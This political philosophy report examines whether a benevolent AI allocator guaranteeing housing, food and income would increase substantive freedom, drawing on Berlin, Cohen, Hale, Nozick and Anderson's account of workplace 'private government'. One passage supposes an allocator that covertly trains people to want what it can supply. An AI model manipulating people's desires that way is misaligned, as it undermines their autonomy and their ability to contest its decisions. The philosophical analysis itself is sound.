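# Would a Benevolent AI Allocator Make People Freer? The Case from Substantive Freedom

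## What the question is and which kinds of freedom it turns on

Political philosophers disagree about whether poverty makes a person less free, or only less able to use the freedom she already has. Those in the classical liberal tradition mostly hold that people are free when others leave them alone. They defend the market partly because nobody in it orders anyone to buy, sell or take a particular job. Socialists and many other egalitarians answer that a person without money is shut out of most of what a rich society offers, and that a guaranteed living would give her access to it. The same dispute arises over automation. If machines did nearly all the work, an AI system could in principle run the economy for people's good and see that everyone had what they need. Would people under such a system be freer than people in a market, or comfortable but less free?

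Take a woman who cleans offices at night. She would like to train as a nurse, or move to the city where her sister lives, or at least get away from a supervisor who changes her shifts at a day's notice. No law forbids any of this, but she stays because the course would cost her the fees and her wages while she studied, moving would take a deposit, and if she quit she would miss the rent within a month.

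Now suppose an AI system guaranteed her housing, food, medical care and an income, whatever she did. She could quit her job without losing her home. She could study, though she would still need a college to admit her and, later, a hospital to hire her. Her home and food would also now depend on a system that she did not build and perhaps could not overrule.

In this report, an allocator is a system that decides or guarantees who gets which goods, and it is benevolent if it aims to benefit the people it serves. An AI allocator could look after the cleaner in three quite different ways.

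In the cash version, the allocator pays everyone an income and leaves landlords, shops and employers in place. *Real Freedom for All* (Van Parijs, 1995) defends an income of this kind. A person keeps the grant when she earns more, so a higher grant makes it easier to work part-time, become self-employed, or accept a lower wage for a job that comes with training. The cleaner could take a care-home trainee post that pays too little to live on, but she would still have to pay market rent.

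In the free-services version, the allocator supplies the basics (a flat, meals, medical care, buses, tuition) without charge, and people still buy everything else on the market. A rent rise can no longer hurt a recipient, but she cannot trade her flat for a smaller one and a piano, as she could if she had its value in cash.

In the direct-allocation version, the allocator itself decides what to produce and who receives most of it, and little of the market survives. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) imagines a dictator who makes every decision about production and allocation, yet reaches exactly the result a market would have reached, with each person making the same things, earning the same income and buying the same goods. Sen argues that people would still lack the freedom to decide for themselves where to work, what to produce and what to consume. An automated economy would soften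 part of this loss, because an allocator with machines to do the work would not need to order the cleaner to do any. But she would still have no say over what the economy makes or what she gets from it.

### Five verdicts on the cleaner

Formal freedom is the law's permission to do something, whether or not one has the means. By this measure, the cleaner is already free to become a nurse, and a guaranteed income would not make her any freer. Direct allocation could reduce formal freedom. If the law reserved production for the allocator, she would no longer be allowed to set up her own cleaning firm and hire staff.

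Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. The term owes its currency to the philosopher Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Nobody bars the cleaner's way into the college, so on a quick reading she has the negative liberty to go. Berlin is more careful. If her poverty were a kind of disease, he writes, it would be an inability and no loss of freedom. If she believes that other people have made arrangements which leave her, and not others, short of money, she can think of herself as coerced. The verdict therefore waits on a theory of why she is poor. (The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a shorter answer: other people physically stop those who cannot pay.)

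Negative liberty concerns how far a ruler interferes, not who the ruler is, so, as Berlin concedes, a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a good deal of it. An unelected allocator could do the same. An AI could also reduce negative liberty, even though the definition mentions only interference by people, because people would have built the allocator and would presumably enforce its decisions. The historian of political thought Skinner (2002), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, sees no reason to insist that a person be responsible. If a blizzard had kept him from his lecture, he says, it would make sense to call that a loss of freedom.

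Positive liberty is being one's own master and directing one's life by one's own reasons. The cleaner has little of it because she has to work nights to pay the rent. An allocator could give her the time and security to make plans and act on them. But if it also chose her course, her flat and her diet, she might end up less her own master than she is now, even if it chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes John Christman's view that a person is positively free when she has weighed her desires against reasonable alternatives, and unfree when manipulation or ignorance produced them. On that view, an allocator that covertly taught the cleaner to want whatever it could supply would reduce her positive liberty without removing any of her options. Berlin feared the ideal of positive liberty because rulers have coerced people in the name of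 their "true" selves.

The case for the allocator is strongest under substantive freedom, or real freedom, which is the range of things a person can actually do or be, given law, means and circumstances. Sen would judge a society primarily by how much of this freedom its members have. Van Parijs makes it one of three conditions for a free society. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) lists them as a well-enforced structure of rights, self-ownership, and the greatest possible opportunity for each person to do whatever she might want to do, with priority for the person who has least. The cleaner has her rights and owns herself but lacks opportunity, which is what separates real freedom from formal freedom.

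Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices and that one does not control, even if it never interferes. Philip Pettit and other republicans, whose tradition is named for the Roman republic, count this as unfreedom in itself. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) repeats the standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone but could step in at any moment. Similarly, the cleaner's supervisor may be pleasant for years, but he dominates her as long as he can cut her shifts without answering to anyone. A guaranteed living reduces his power over her because she can afford to leave. But it also puts her under a far greater power, which she may control no better than she controlled him.

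### MacCallum's formula

The American philosopher MacCallum (1967) argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* that every claim about freedom has the same three parts: X is free from Y to do (or become) Z. X is an agent, Y is whatever might prevent her, and Z is what she might do or become. "Freedom from" and "freedom to" are therefore parts of any such claim, not two kinds of freedom, so he thought it a mistake to respond to verdicts like those above by asking which kind is the real one. When people disagree about whether someone is free, they usually disagree about what can count as X, Y or Z.

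The cleaner is free from legal prohibition to train as a nurse, but she is not free from lack of money to do so. Both statements are true, and a libertarian and a socialist can accept both. They disagree about whether lack of money belongs in the place of Y. MacCallum gives a similar example of a man whose social or economic circumstances stop him from raising a family, though no law does. Calling him free to raise one, when we mean only that no law forbids it, invites misunderstanding.

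Philosophers disagree about which obstacles count as Y, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their views by how broad they are. Friedrich Hayek counts only obstacles that other people create intentionally, so on his view a cleaner made poor by impersonal market forces is unable to train but not unfree to do so. Others also count unintended obstacles for which somebody is responsible. The broadest view, which the encyclopedia ascribes to Sen and Van Parijs among others, counts obstacles from any source, which makes unfreedom the same as inability.

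Skinner resists that last step. He says a blind man is neither free nor unfree to read, because he lacks the ability and nobody has taken it from him. But Skinner also credits Sen with showing that people who seem simply to lack power have often lost it because others failed to fix conditions they could easily have fixed. MacCallum reports a similar argument from those who count natural obstacles as limits on freedom, that what matters to someone choosing a policy is whether, and how easily, human arrangements can remove a difficulty. So the more an AI allocator could easily put right, the harder it becomes to describe the cleaner's situation as bad luck, and the more of it counts as unfreedom on these views.

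Disputes about positive liberty are often about whether X, the agent, is the cleaner with the wishes she has or a wiser self who would choose better. Disputes about economic liberty are often about Z, what the agent is free to do, since running a business may be central to one person's life and of no interest to another. Republicans focus on Y, the constraint, and count a power as a constraint even if nobody has used it yet.

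The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* gives Berlin's objection to the formula, that a man struggling against his chains need not have any aim beyond getting them off. This does not seem decisive, because MacCallum could answer that the man wants to be free to do whatever he may later choose. Skinner makes the better objection that, for the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, freedom is the achievement of having realised the best in oneself, not the absence of an obstacle. If Green is right, no allocator can guarantee freedom, since it can offer the cleaner a nursing course but cannot live a good life for her. But most of the dispute over guaranteed provision is about opportunities, and the formula works well enough for those.

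### The argument in four premises

The case for the allocator runs as follows.

1. Markets restrict people who lack money, and people who depend on employers, in ways that count as unfreedom.
2. Guaranteed provision removes those restrictions.
3. The economic liberties that people lose (the legal freedoms to own, buy, sell, contract, choose an occupation and run a business) matter less than the options they gain.
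4. The allocator's own power does not cancel the gain.

Therefore, people would be freer under the allocator than in a market.

We assume for the sake of argument that the allocator is benevolent and competent. It wants the cleaner to do well, and it knows how to get flats built and meals delivered. Both assumptions are very large. Economists have long argued that a central planner would lack the information and incentives to match a competitive market, and Sen has to set that argument aside for his example of a dictator to work. Nobody has shown how to guarantee benevolence either. We grant both assumptions to find out whether the case for the allocator would succeed even then.

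The dispute over premise 1 is about what can count as Y. Premise 2 is more a matter of fact, and the answer depends on the version of the allocator. Cash frees the cleaner from the fear of missing next month's rent, but a landlord can still turn her away. Direct allocation removes the landlord, and much more must then be outweighed for premise 3 to hold.

Berlin lists five things that the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend on: how many possibilities are open to her, how easy each is to realise, how much each matters in her plan of life, how far deliberate human acts open or close them, and what value her society puts on them. He doubts that weighing these could ever yield a precise total, but thinks rough comparisons between whole ways of life are possible. He also argues that if people give up some liberty for the sake of equality, and nobody's individual liberty grows as a result,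 then liberty has shrunk, however good the cause. So premise 3 holds only if the cleaner ends up freer, not just safer or better fed.

Some evidence suggests that people highly value control over their work. Sen cites the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman on the American South after the abolition of slavery. Planters tried to rebuild their work gangs by offering freed people wages more than double what they had received as slaves, but the attempts generally failed. Gang labour was far worse than anything a benevolent allocator would have in mind, so we cannot infer from it how the cleaner would choose. But it is evidence against assuming that a large enough rise in income will always make up for a loss of control.

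Benevolence may not secure premise 4, although it seems to. MacCallum asks why colonial peoples might believe themselves freer under local tyrants than under possibly benevolent colonial administrators. Berlin attributed this largely to a hunger for status. MacCallum took the belief more seriously, because there may be good reasons to regard rule by one's own people as self-rule. An AI allocator would not belong to any people, so those reasons would not apply to its rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's standard to AI and argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates its citizens if they have no effective means of contesting what it does. By that standard, the cleaner would need some way to challenge the allocator's decisions about her, including those made for her own good.

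## Why lacking money is lacking freedom

The case for the allocator begins with the claim that markets make people without money less free. Defenders of the market usually reply that a cleaner is free to train as a nurse and merely cannot afford it. In *Freedom and Money*, first given as a lecture in 1998 in memory of his former teacher Isaiah Berlin, G. A. Cohen tries to refute that reply using its defenders' own definition of freedom. Berlin thought that poverty counts as a loss of freedom only on certain theories of why a person is poor, while Cohen thinks it counts whatever the explanation.

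He reconstructs the right-wing argument in five steps:

(1) Interference by other people reduces a person's freedom, but a lack of means does not.

(2) To lack money is to lack means, not to face interference.

(3) So poverty does not bring a lack of freedom with it.

(4) The primary task of government is to protect freedom.

(5) So relieving poverty is not part of the primary task of government.

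The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject (1), (2) or (4). People on the left often reject (1) by asking how a person can be free to do what she is unable to do. Berlin and the American philosopher John Rawls accept (1) to (3) but reject (4), because they think a lack of means can matter as much as a lack of freedom. Cohen sets both replies aside and rejects (2), which as far as he knew nobody in the literature had contested. If he is right, a libertarian who keeps her definition of freedom must still admit that poverty reduces it.

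### Liberty and its worth

Berlin separated liberty from the conditions of its exercise. He wrote that a man who is too poor, too ignorant or too feeble to use his legal rights still has the liberty they give him, even though it is nothing to him. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls similarly said that poverty affects the "worth of liberty" and not liberty itself. On this view, the cleaner and a surgeon's daughter have the same liberty to go to college, but it is worth more to the daughter.

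Neither man drew the distinction to excuse poverty. Berlin thought governments had a stringent duty to raise living standards. But the distinction affects how we describe what governments do. Berlin praised Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal as a compromise between individual liberty and economic security, which implies that Americans gave up some liberty for security. Cohen replies that Berlin himself defined liberty as the absence of obstacles that other people put up or leave in place. People who became more secure faced fewer such obstacles, so they gained liberty. The rich may have lost some, but it does not follow that total liberty fell.

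Cohen also finds an inconsistency in Rawls, who denies that being unable to use a liberty restricts it but says elsewhere that vague laws restrict liberty by making people afraid to use it. Rawls could answer that people fear vague laws because officials may enforce them, whereas nobody threatens the poor. But this answer restates (2), so it works only if (2) is true.

### The train and the sweater

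Cohen's argument against (2) starts from an account of property. If Ann owns a bicycle and Ben does not, Ann may ride it undisturbed, and somebody will normally stop Ben if he tries. Distributing property therefore means distributing rights of interference. If Ann puts the bicycle up for sale, Ben can remove the interference by paying her. He was not free to ride the bicycle before he paid, so money gives him a new freedom rather than just helping him use one he already had.

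An able-bodied woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow can walk to the platform and step into the carriage, but the conductor will keep her off the train or throw her off it. If she picks up a sweater at Selfridges, the London department store, and walks out without paying, someone will stop her outside and take it back. She may stay at home because she knows this, in which case nobody actually stops her. Cohen still counts her liability to interference as interference. He has to, because otherwise a dictator's subjects would be free to do whatever they were too frightened to try.

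This is why he objects to Berlin grouping the man who is too poor with the man who is too ignorant or too feeble. The woman on the platform could travel to Glasgow if nobody stopped her, whereas a man too feeble to climb a hill would fail even if nobody interfered.

Cohen accepts that money is neither always enough to get the sweater nor always needed. He borrows a term from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and calls money an "inus" condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Money is insufficient because the shop must also be willing to sell and the buyer must be old enough to make a contract, but these requirements apply to rich and poor alike. Money is necessary for buying the sweater, which is one reliable way to get it, though the shop could also give it away. A rich woman is not free to take the sweater without paying either, but unlike the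 poor woman, she is free to take it by paying.

Cohen then imagines two passengers trying to board a plane. The state stops one because she has no passport, and the airline stops the other because she has no ticket. Each is unfree to board because someone blocks her way. This holds even if only government interference reduces liberty, since in a law-abiding society the airline can keep people off its planes only because the state will back it up.

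Late in life, Berlin still held that a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means. If a man-made economic system has kept him poor, Berlin said, it has deprived him of the freedom to earn money, not of the freedom to rent the room. This argument does not seem to work, because if the poor man goes up to the room and lies down on the bed, the hotel staff will remove him, however he became poor.

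### What follows for an allocator's entitlements

Cohen compares money with permissions that a state issues directly. In his example, a society has no money and the state owns everything. Each person holds tickets that list what she may do, such as plough a certain field or go to a certain opera, and armed force stops her if she tries anything else, so her tickets set out her freedoms. Each ticket could also offer a choice between combinations of actions, such as A, B, C and D or B, C, D and E. A sum of money is in effect a very general ticket of this kind. The woman on the platform is like a citizen whose tickets do not include a trip to Glasgow, and her freedom is the same whether a computer records her tickets or her bank balance.

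The comparison between tickets and money is not exact, because a ticket guarantees access, while a private owner may refuse to sell. Cohen therefore gives the state's administrators a little discretion to favour some people and turn others away, to the same extent that sellers do. Sellers seldom refuse a paying customer, so money largely determines what people are free to do in a market society, as tickets do in Cohen's imagined one.

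An AI allocator would issue tickets in this sense. If it assigns the cleaner a flat, nobody may evict her, so she gains freedom even as libertarians define it. But the allocator also makes her unfree to use anything it assigns to someone else. If she moves into a neighbour's flat, a person or a machine will have to remove her. Guaranteed provision therefore changes what each person is free to use, but it doesn't remove every restriction.

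A free seat on Friday's train to Glasgow, like a free flat, gives the cleaner less freedom than its value in cash, because cash gives her more alternatives. To match cash, the allocator would have to offer her a very long list of alternatives or let her trade what it gives her. Cohen mentions tradeable tickets as a possibility, and he remarks that minds more powerful than ours could look at a five-pound note and see everything it frees us to do. An AI could perhaps compile such a list, though whoever ran the system would still decide what to include.

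The amount of discretion the allocator has also matters. Cohen stipulates that his administrators are no more capricious than shopkeepers. A real allocator might be much less capricious if fixed rules required it to honour every entitlement. But if it did turn the cleaner away, she could not try the shop next door, so a single refusal would have the same effect as every owner refusing her at once.

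### Hale on owners and officials

The American legal theorist Robert Hale had made much of the case against (2) seventy-five years earlier in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale 1923), a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted government to prevent private coercion and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. He thought that when the state protects property, it merely stops non-owners from using force against owners. Hale points out that the state also stops non-owners from using the property without force. The owner can choose whether to lift this ban, so he can charge for lifting it. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying legal permission to eat them.

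People can easily do without peanuts, but not without food. Hale observes that no law forbids a penniless man to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any food that exists, because all of it belongs to someone. He may not grow his own either, because somebody owns the land. He has to get money from people who have it, on terms they accept.

Hale uses "coercion" to mean pressure on someone to act against his will, and he insists that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. In this sense, workers coerce employers by threatening to leave, and customers coerce shops by withholding their money. People's incomes depend on how strong their threats are. In his later *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, Hale grants that no government in a free economy assigns people jobs or rations of coffee, but says that freedom of contract involves more coercion than people generally realise.

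Hale also wrote that if the law took control of a factory from its owner and gave it to public officials or the workers' union, it would only transfer the power to constrain to different people, leaving the amount of constraint unchanged. Whether people could then do more of what they wanted would depend on the facts. Traffic police constrain drivers, and most people get about more freely as a result. An allocator might likewise let the cleaner do more of what she wants, but on Hale's view she could not expect it to end coercion.

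Hale's reasoning may stretch the word "coercion" too far. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 post by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, points out that people also have a legal right to exclude others from their bodies. By Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Hale could accept this, since he did not think coercion was always wrong. But then we can't object to an arrangement just because it is coercive. Zwolinski proposes judging coercion by degree, and argues that it matters less when people have alternatives, when their vital interests are safe and when power is dispersed. A benevolent allocator would protect vital interests very well but, at least if it owned most of the economy, would leave power highly concentrated.

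### The moralised definition of freedom

The strongest reply to Cohen is to change what counts as interference. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that stopping a person from doing what she has no right to do does not reduce her freedom. In *Liberty and justice*, Bader explains that a person is free to do something if she has a right to do it and nobody violates her rights by preventing her, and unfree if she has the right and somebody does. If she has no right to do it, she is neither free nor unfree to do it. On this view, the woman on the platform has no right to a seat, so the conductor takes no freedom from her, just as the police take none from a man when they stop him from going on a killing spree.

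This definition preserves (2), but it implausibly implies that locking a justly convicted murderer in his cell does not make him unfree, because he has no right to leave. Cohen finds it obvious that a police officer who arrests a trespasser makes the trespasser unfree, whether or not the arrest is justified.

The definition leads to some odd usage, but the more serious problem is that it makes the libertarian defense of property circular. To know whether the conductor reduces the woman's freedom, we must first know whether the railway company rightfully owns the train. So we cannot defend the company's ownership by saying that it protects freedom, because that already assumes the ownership is rightful. Hale had noticed the same circularity in the use of "coercion". People call a form of pressure coercive because they think it wrong, and then condemn it for being coercive.

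Bader adds that any theory of justice can use the trick. An egalitarian who believes justice requires equal shares can say that taking a rich man's surplus does not infringe his liberty, since he had no right to it. A defender of the allocator could say the same about closing every private firm in the country. That argument would not prove that the allocator leaves people free, and the libertarian version is equally weak.

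The moralised view still has some merit. Bader connects it with the idea that we should respect liberty, whereas the rival view treats liberty as a good to promote. If someone locks you in a room without any right to, he wrongs you even if you didn't want to leave, and counting your lost opportunities misses this. But this concerns which interferences are wrong. It gives us no reason to think the woman on the platform is as free to travel as the passengers who paid.

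Cohen admits that a libertarian can also defend her policies without appealing to freedom. He expects to persuade only people who lean to the right because they care about liberty and think right-wing policies protect it.

### Permission without means

Jonathan Wolff argued in 1997 that left and right were talking about different things. He used "freedom" for real possibility and "liberty" for permissibility. He agreed with the left that permission does not make something possible, but said the left was wrong to ignore the value of permission. Someone who cannot use a liberty might still value it because she likes living in a tolerant and varied society, because people she cares about can use it, or because she may be able to use it later. Cohen answers that in each case she really values a freedom, either someone else's now or her own in the future.

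He then offers a better reason than any of Wolff's. Even if he had no wish to visit Australia and could never afford to, he would take it as an insult if a state forbade him to go. The state would be passing judgment on his status, which a railway company does not do when it refuses to carry him for free. This concedes a good deal to Wolff, because it means permission can matter even to someone who will never have the means to use it. If direct allocation made it illegal to start a cleaning firm, the cleaner would lose something even if she had never had the money to start one.

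The point also applies to an allocator's reasons for refusing people. An allocator that refuses the cleaner a trip to Glasgow because the train is full treats her much as a railway company would. If it refuses because it has concluded she would be better off at home, it has judged her unfit to decide for herself, and she could reasonably resent this even if the conclusion were correct.

### Neufeld's use of the argument against Rawls

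In *Freedom, money and justice as fairness*, Neufeld (2017) accepts Cohen's point about money and asks how it affects Rawls's theory. Rawls's first principle gives all citizens the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience. His difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The first principle has "lexical priority", so no economic gain, however large, can justify a loss of basic liberty. That ranking is easy to defend if only the first principle concerns freedom. If money shapes freedom too, it is harder to see why people choosing principles for their society would rank one so far above the other.

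Neufeld answers by putting a third principle above both, which guarantees basic needs and includes a right to adequate discretionary time. Rawls had left room for a similar principle. *Types of Justice* (2018) quotes his remark that below a certain level of well-being and education people "simply cannot take part in society as citizens".

On this ranking, the allocator's guarantee of food, housing and free time would come before everything else, even freedom of speech if the two conflicted. But once it had met those needs, the allocator could not restrict speech to make people richer. This ranking supports the allocator with more qualifications than the case for it needs, but it comes from a liberal theory and treats time, as well as goods, as something people need to be free.

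### What the argument leaves open

In the 1980s, John Gray published two papers against Cohen's claims about property. More recently, Freiman observes in an unpublished draft, *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, that every way of distributing sweaters relies on force. If a state hands them out by queue or lottery, it must stop people who jump the queue or take a sweater they didn't win. Cohen would agree, since he says the same about his own ticket society.

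Freiman argues that capitalism still interferes less. Under capitalism, bakers may pool their ovens and form a cooperative. A socialist state would not let a member of a cooperative bakery leave with a tenth of the equipment, or let a man with an oven at home hire his neighbour to help him bake for profit. The departing member is a poor example, because an employee of a private bakery may not take any equipment either. The ban on hiring is a real loss of freedom, but it would apply under direct allocation and not if the allocator only paid people cash. Freiman himself notes that a capitalist state could pay everyone a basic income.

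Cohen notes a difference between passports and plane tickets that further complicates the comparison. A government can give one person a passport without depriving anyone else, but seats on a plane are scarce, so giving one person a seat means denying it to someone else. People who value freedom can therefore propose abolishing passports, but they cannot propose abolishing tickets in the same way. If automation could supply sweaters at almost no cost, refusing someone a sweater would be more like refusing her a passport. Flats with a river view would still be scarce, and somebody would have to go without one.

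Cohen does not claim to have shown that a society with money is worse, or even less free, than one without it. Every society gives people some freedoms and denies them others, and his argument shows only that money is one way of doing this. He limits his claim in this way despite a lifelong commitment to a democratic socialism without markets, which *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism* traces. He even allows that many people will prefer a money economy, because their freedom there depends less directly on the state. Some defenders of capitalism turn this into a general principle that people are freer when many different owners hold property. Cohen replies that a market socialist society that spread ownership more widely would then be better still. The same principle implies that an allocator that owned everything would be worse than either system.

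## Dependence on wages and the power of employers

Most people who lack money get it by working for someone who has more, so the first premise of the case for the allocator is about employers as well as prices. The cleaner puts up with her supervisor because she needs the wage. To call her unfree, we need to know why she cannot leave wage work and what an employer can do to someone who cannot leave.

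### The locked room

Marx and his followers held that workers under capitalism have to sell their labour power, their capacity to work, to people who own businesses. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), G. A. Cohen pointed out that some immigrants had arrived in Britain with very little, worked punishing hours, saved, and opened small shops. Most British workers were no worse placed than these immigrants had been. If the shopkeepers had an acceptable way out of wage labour, so did most British workers, who therefore did not have to sell their labour power.

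Cohen accepted that conclusion but argued that workers were still unfree. He imagined ten people in a locked room with a single heavy key. Any one of them could use it to leave, but the door would then close for good behind them. Nobody tries to leave, and nobody would stop anyone who did. Each of the ten is therefore free to leave, but at least nine must stay.

Even if any one worker can leave wage labour, it does not follow that all of them can, because each worker's freedom to leave depends on most of the others staying. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, which a group suffers when its members cannot all do something, even if any one of them can. A cleaner might, with a loan and some luck, set up her own cleaning firm. But the firm would need cleaners, and if every cleaner in the city did the same, there would be nobody to hire. A capitalist economy needs a large hired workforce,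 so only a minority can leave.

The philosopher George Brenkert objected to Cohen's concession that each worker is free to leave the working class. Cohen (1985) defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, arguing that there are more ways out than workers trying to take them. John Gray, who thinks capitalist institutions promote freedom best, attacked the other half of Cohen's argument. His 1980s paper *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* argues that Cohen conflates at least three arguments and that his case fails at several points.

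One worry is that collective unfreedom is very common and usually harmless. Cohen gives the case of a hotel with a hundred guests and a coach trip for the first forty who apply. If only thirty want to go, the guests are collectively unfree to take the trip, but nobody has a complaint. He answers that collective unfreedom matters when it keeps people in something bad, and that workers who cannot all leave wage labour must put themselves under other people's control. The locked room argument is therefore incomplete without an account of what happens to people at work.

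The argument also needs evidence about how many workers can leave wage work. Sandrine Blanc has suggested that gig work, such as driving for Uber, brings back something like the self-employment that was common before factories. Cetty (2022), in *Talking About Private Government*, collects figures that count against this. In 2017, 6.9 per cent of American workers were self-employed in their main job, no more than in 1995 or 2005. Tax records for 2016 show that about 1 per cent of the workforce worked through online labour platforms, and fewer than half of those people earned more than $2,500 from them that year. The figures are old, and they do not show how many people would like to leave wage work. Few people would be self-employed if leaving were hard, but also if, as in Cohen's room, hardly anyone tried to leave.

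A guaranteed income would give the cleaner another way out of wage work, but it would not by itself end the collective unfreedom. Taxes on what people produce would fund it, and if everyone relied on it and stopped working, there would soon be nothing to tax. Each person could therefore quit only if most others kept working. An allocator with machines to do the work would remove this condition, so everyone could quit at once.

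### Working or starving

Suppose the cleaner must take the job or go hungry. Robert Nozick would say that she may still take it voluntarily. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that when other people's actions limit our options, whether our choice is voluntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

Nozick's example is a small marriage market. Twenty-six women all rank twenty-six men in the same order, and the men also agree on how to rank the women. The two most popular people marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until Z, who is ranked last, can marry only the last remaining person or nobody. Z would have preferred any of the other twenty-five, but they did Z no wrong by marrying someone else. Nozick concludes that if Z marries, Z does so voluntarily. He draws the same conclusion about a worker who must choose between a disagreeable job and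 starvation because of other people's legitimate choices.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Z can survive without marrying. If Z would die without a spouse, few people would call the marriage voluntary, even if the other fifty people had done nothing wrong. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers a better test, under which a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, a woman lives in a town surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die on the way, so she does not stay voluntarily, even though no one has violated her rights.

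Nozick's test is also circular in the same way as his definition of freedom, because we cannot apply it until we know who rightfully owns what. He did not claim that people had acquired existing property justly, so even on his view we cannot assume that the cleaner chose freely.

He is right, though, that consent can be valid without an acceptable alternative. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative to it, and her consent still counts. Likewise, the cleaner's lack of alternatives need not make her contract void or her employer a criminal. But the case for the allocator requires only that she is not free to refuse.

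American workers had made a similar complaint a century earlier. In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch describes the ideas of the Knights of Labor, a very large workers' organisation of the 1880s. The Knights drew on the republican idea that a free person has no master, and concluded that wage labour was incompatible with freedom. A worker could leave any one employer but still had to work for another, because other people owned what she needed to earn a living. Gourevitch calls this structural domination and distinguishes it from the personal domination of a boss who can give arbitrary orders. The Knights hoped that worker-owned cooperatives would end both. A guaranteed living would deal with structural domination, but it would not change what a boss may do to workers who stay.

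### Anderson on private government

In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most Americans work under a kind of dictatorship, with the chief executive as dictator. She compares the workplace to a government that assigns almost everyone a superior they cannot vote out. Superiors can change their orders without notice, read people's email, search them and forbid certain topics of conversation. The government owns all the equipment and plans production centrally. It cannot imprison anyone, so its usual punishment is exile, which in the workplace means being fired.

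By her definition, a person lives under private government in some part of life if (1) authorities can give that person orders and punish disobedience, and (2) across a wide range of cases, they treat what they order and why they punish as none of that person's business. "Private" here means that the people in charge keep the government's affairs from the people they govern, not that the government is in the private sector. An absolute monarchy is a private government, but a club whose members can question and remove its officers is not.

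The legal basis for this in the United States is employment at will, the default rule that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none. The law makes exceptions, notably for discrimination, family and medical leave, and union activity. Otherwise, Anderson argues, workers in effect cede all their rights to the employer for as long as they hold the job. Hardly anyone below the top ranks negotiates these terms. A staff handbook may promise limits on the boss's authority, but in most states a standard disclaimer cancels the promise.

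Some of her examples come from inside the workplace. In her preface, she reports that Walmart banned staff from chatting on duty, calling this "time theft", and that Apple's shop workers waited unpaid for up to half an hour a day for managers to search their belongings. Nabisco threatened women on a production line with three-day suspensions for using the toilet. Federal regulators did not require employers to recognise workers' right to use one until 1998.

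Employers have also used their power outside working hours. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to workers' homes unannounced. To earn five dollars a day, a worker had to keep a clean house, eat a diet the company thought healthy, avoid drink and refuse lodgers. More recently, Penn State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they did not answer a health survey with questions about their marriages, sexual conduct and pregnancy plans. LPE Project's *Democratizing the Workplace* describes employers monitoring workers' moods and voice levels, and observes that courts have repeatedly treated signing the employment contract as consent to such practices.

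Anderson accepts that custom, decency and market pressure keep most employers from using their full authority, and she does not present these cases as typical. Her complaint is that workers' liberty depends on their employers' restraint. She counts about 80 per cent of American employees as exposed, including 25 per cent who recognise that they work under a dictatorship and 55 per cent who are one bad managerial decision away from recognising it. The larger group lacks the protection of high rank, stardom or a union contract, so its size measures how many workers are vulnerable, not how many have been mistreated. The figures also reflect American law, and Anderson notes that European workers have much stronger protection against harassment.

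She would keep managers. Between the Civil War and the First World War, some New England factories tried to do without them by having independent contractors each carry out one stage of production on the owner's machines. The contractors hoarded information, delayed innovations and wore out the machinery. A firm with managers avoids much of this because they can move people between tasks when something unexpected happens, and no contract could list all those orders in advance. This explains why a supervisor may send the cleaner to a different floor, but not why he may sack her for supporting a political candidate.

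### Whether workers can just quit

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that firms have any special authority. They wrote that an employer can only fire or sue a worker, just as a customer can "fire" his grocer by shopping elsewhere. Anderson replies that this is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Employers can also impose milder punishments, such as worse hours, dirtier tasks and lower pay. And a worker who quits loses her claim to unemployment insurance, so leaving may cost her more than being fired would.

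The economist Tyler Cowen defends the right to quit more carefully. In his *Tanner lecture comment* (2015), he objects that Anderson treats practical trade-offs as an afterthought. Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, a longer version of the 2022 review, sets out the rest of Cowen's case as it appears in the book. It is hardly neutral, since it was published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to American unions, and Anderson wrote its preface, but it quotes Cowen at length.

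Cowen grants that most workers lose a lot by leaving a job, and he blames government for tying health insurance, pensions and immigration status to employment. He denies that employers have much monopsony power, the power to hold down wages when workers have few other options. He says even Walmart has it only in a few small parts of the country.

As the economist Alan Manning argues, finding an equally good job takes time and money even when there are many employers. A firm that pays a little less than its rivals therefore loses only some of its staff. Cowen would be right that monopsony is rare if it required a town with one employer, but a firm can have monopsony power despite having rivals. How many staff a lower-paying firm keeps depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, ε, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows if it raises pay by 1 per cent.

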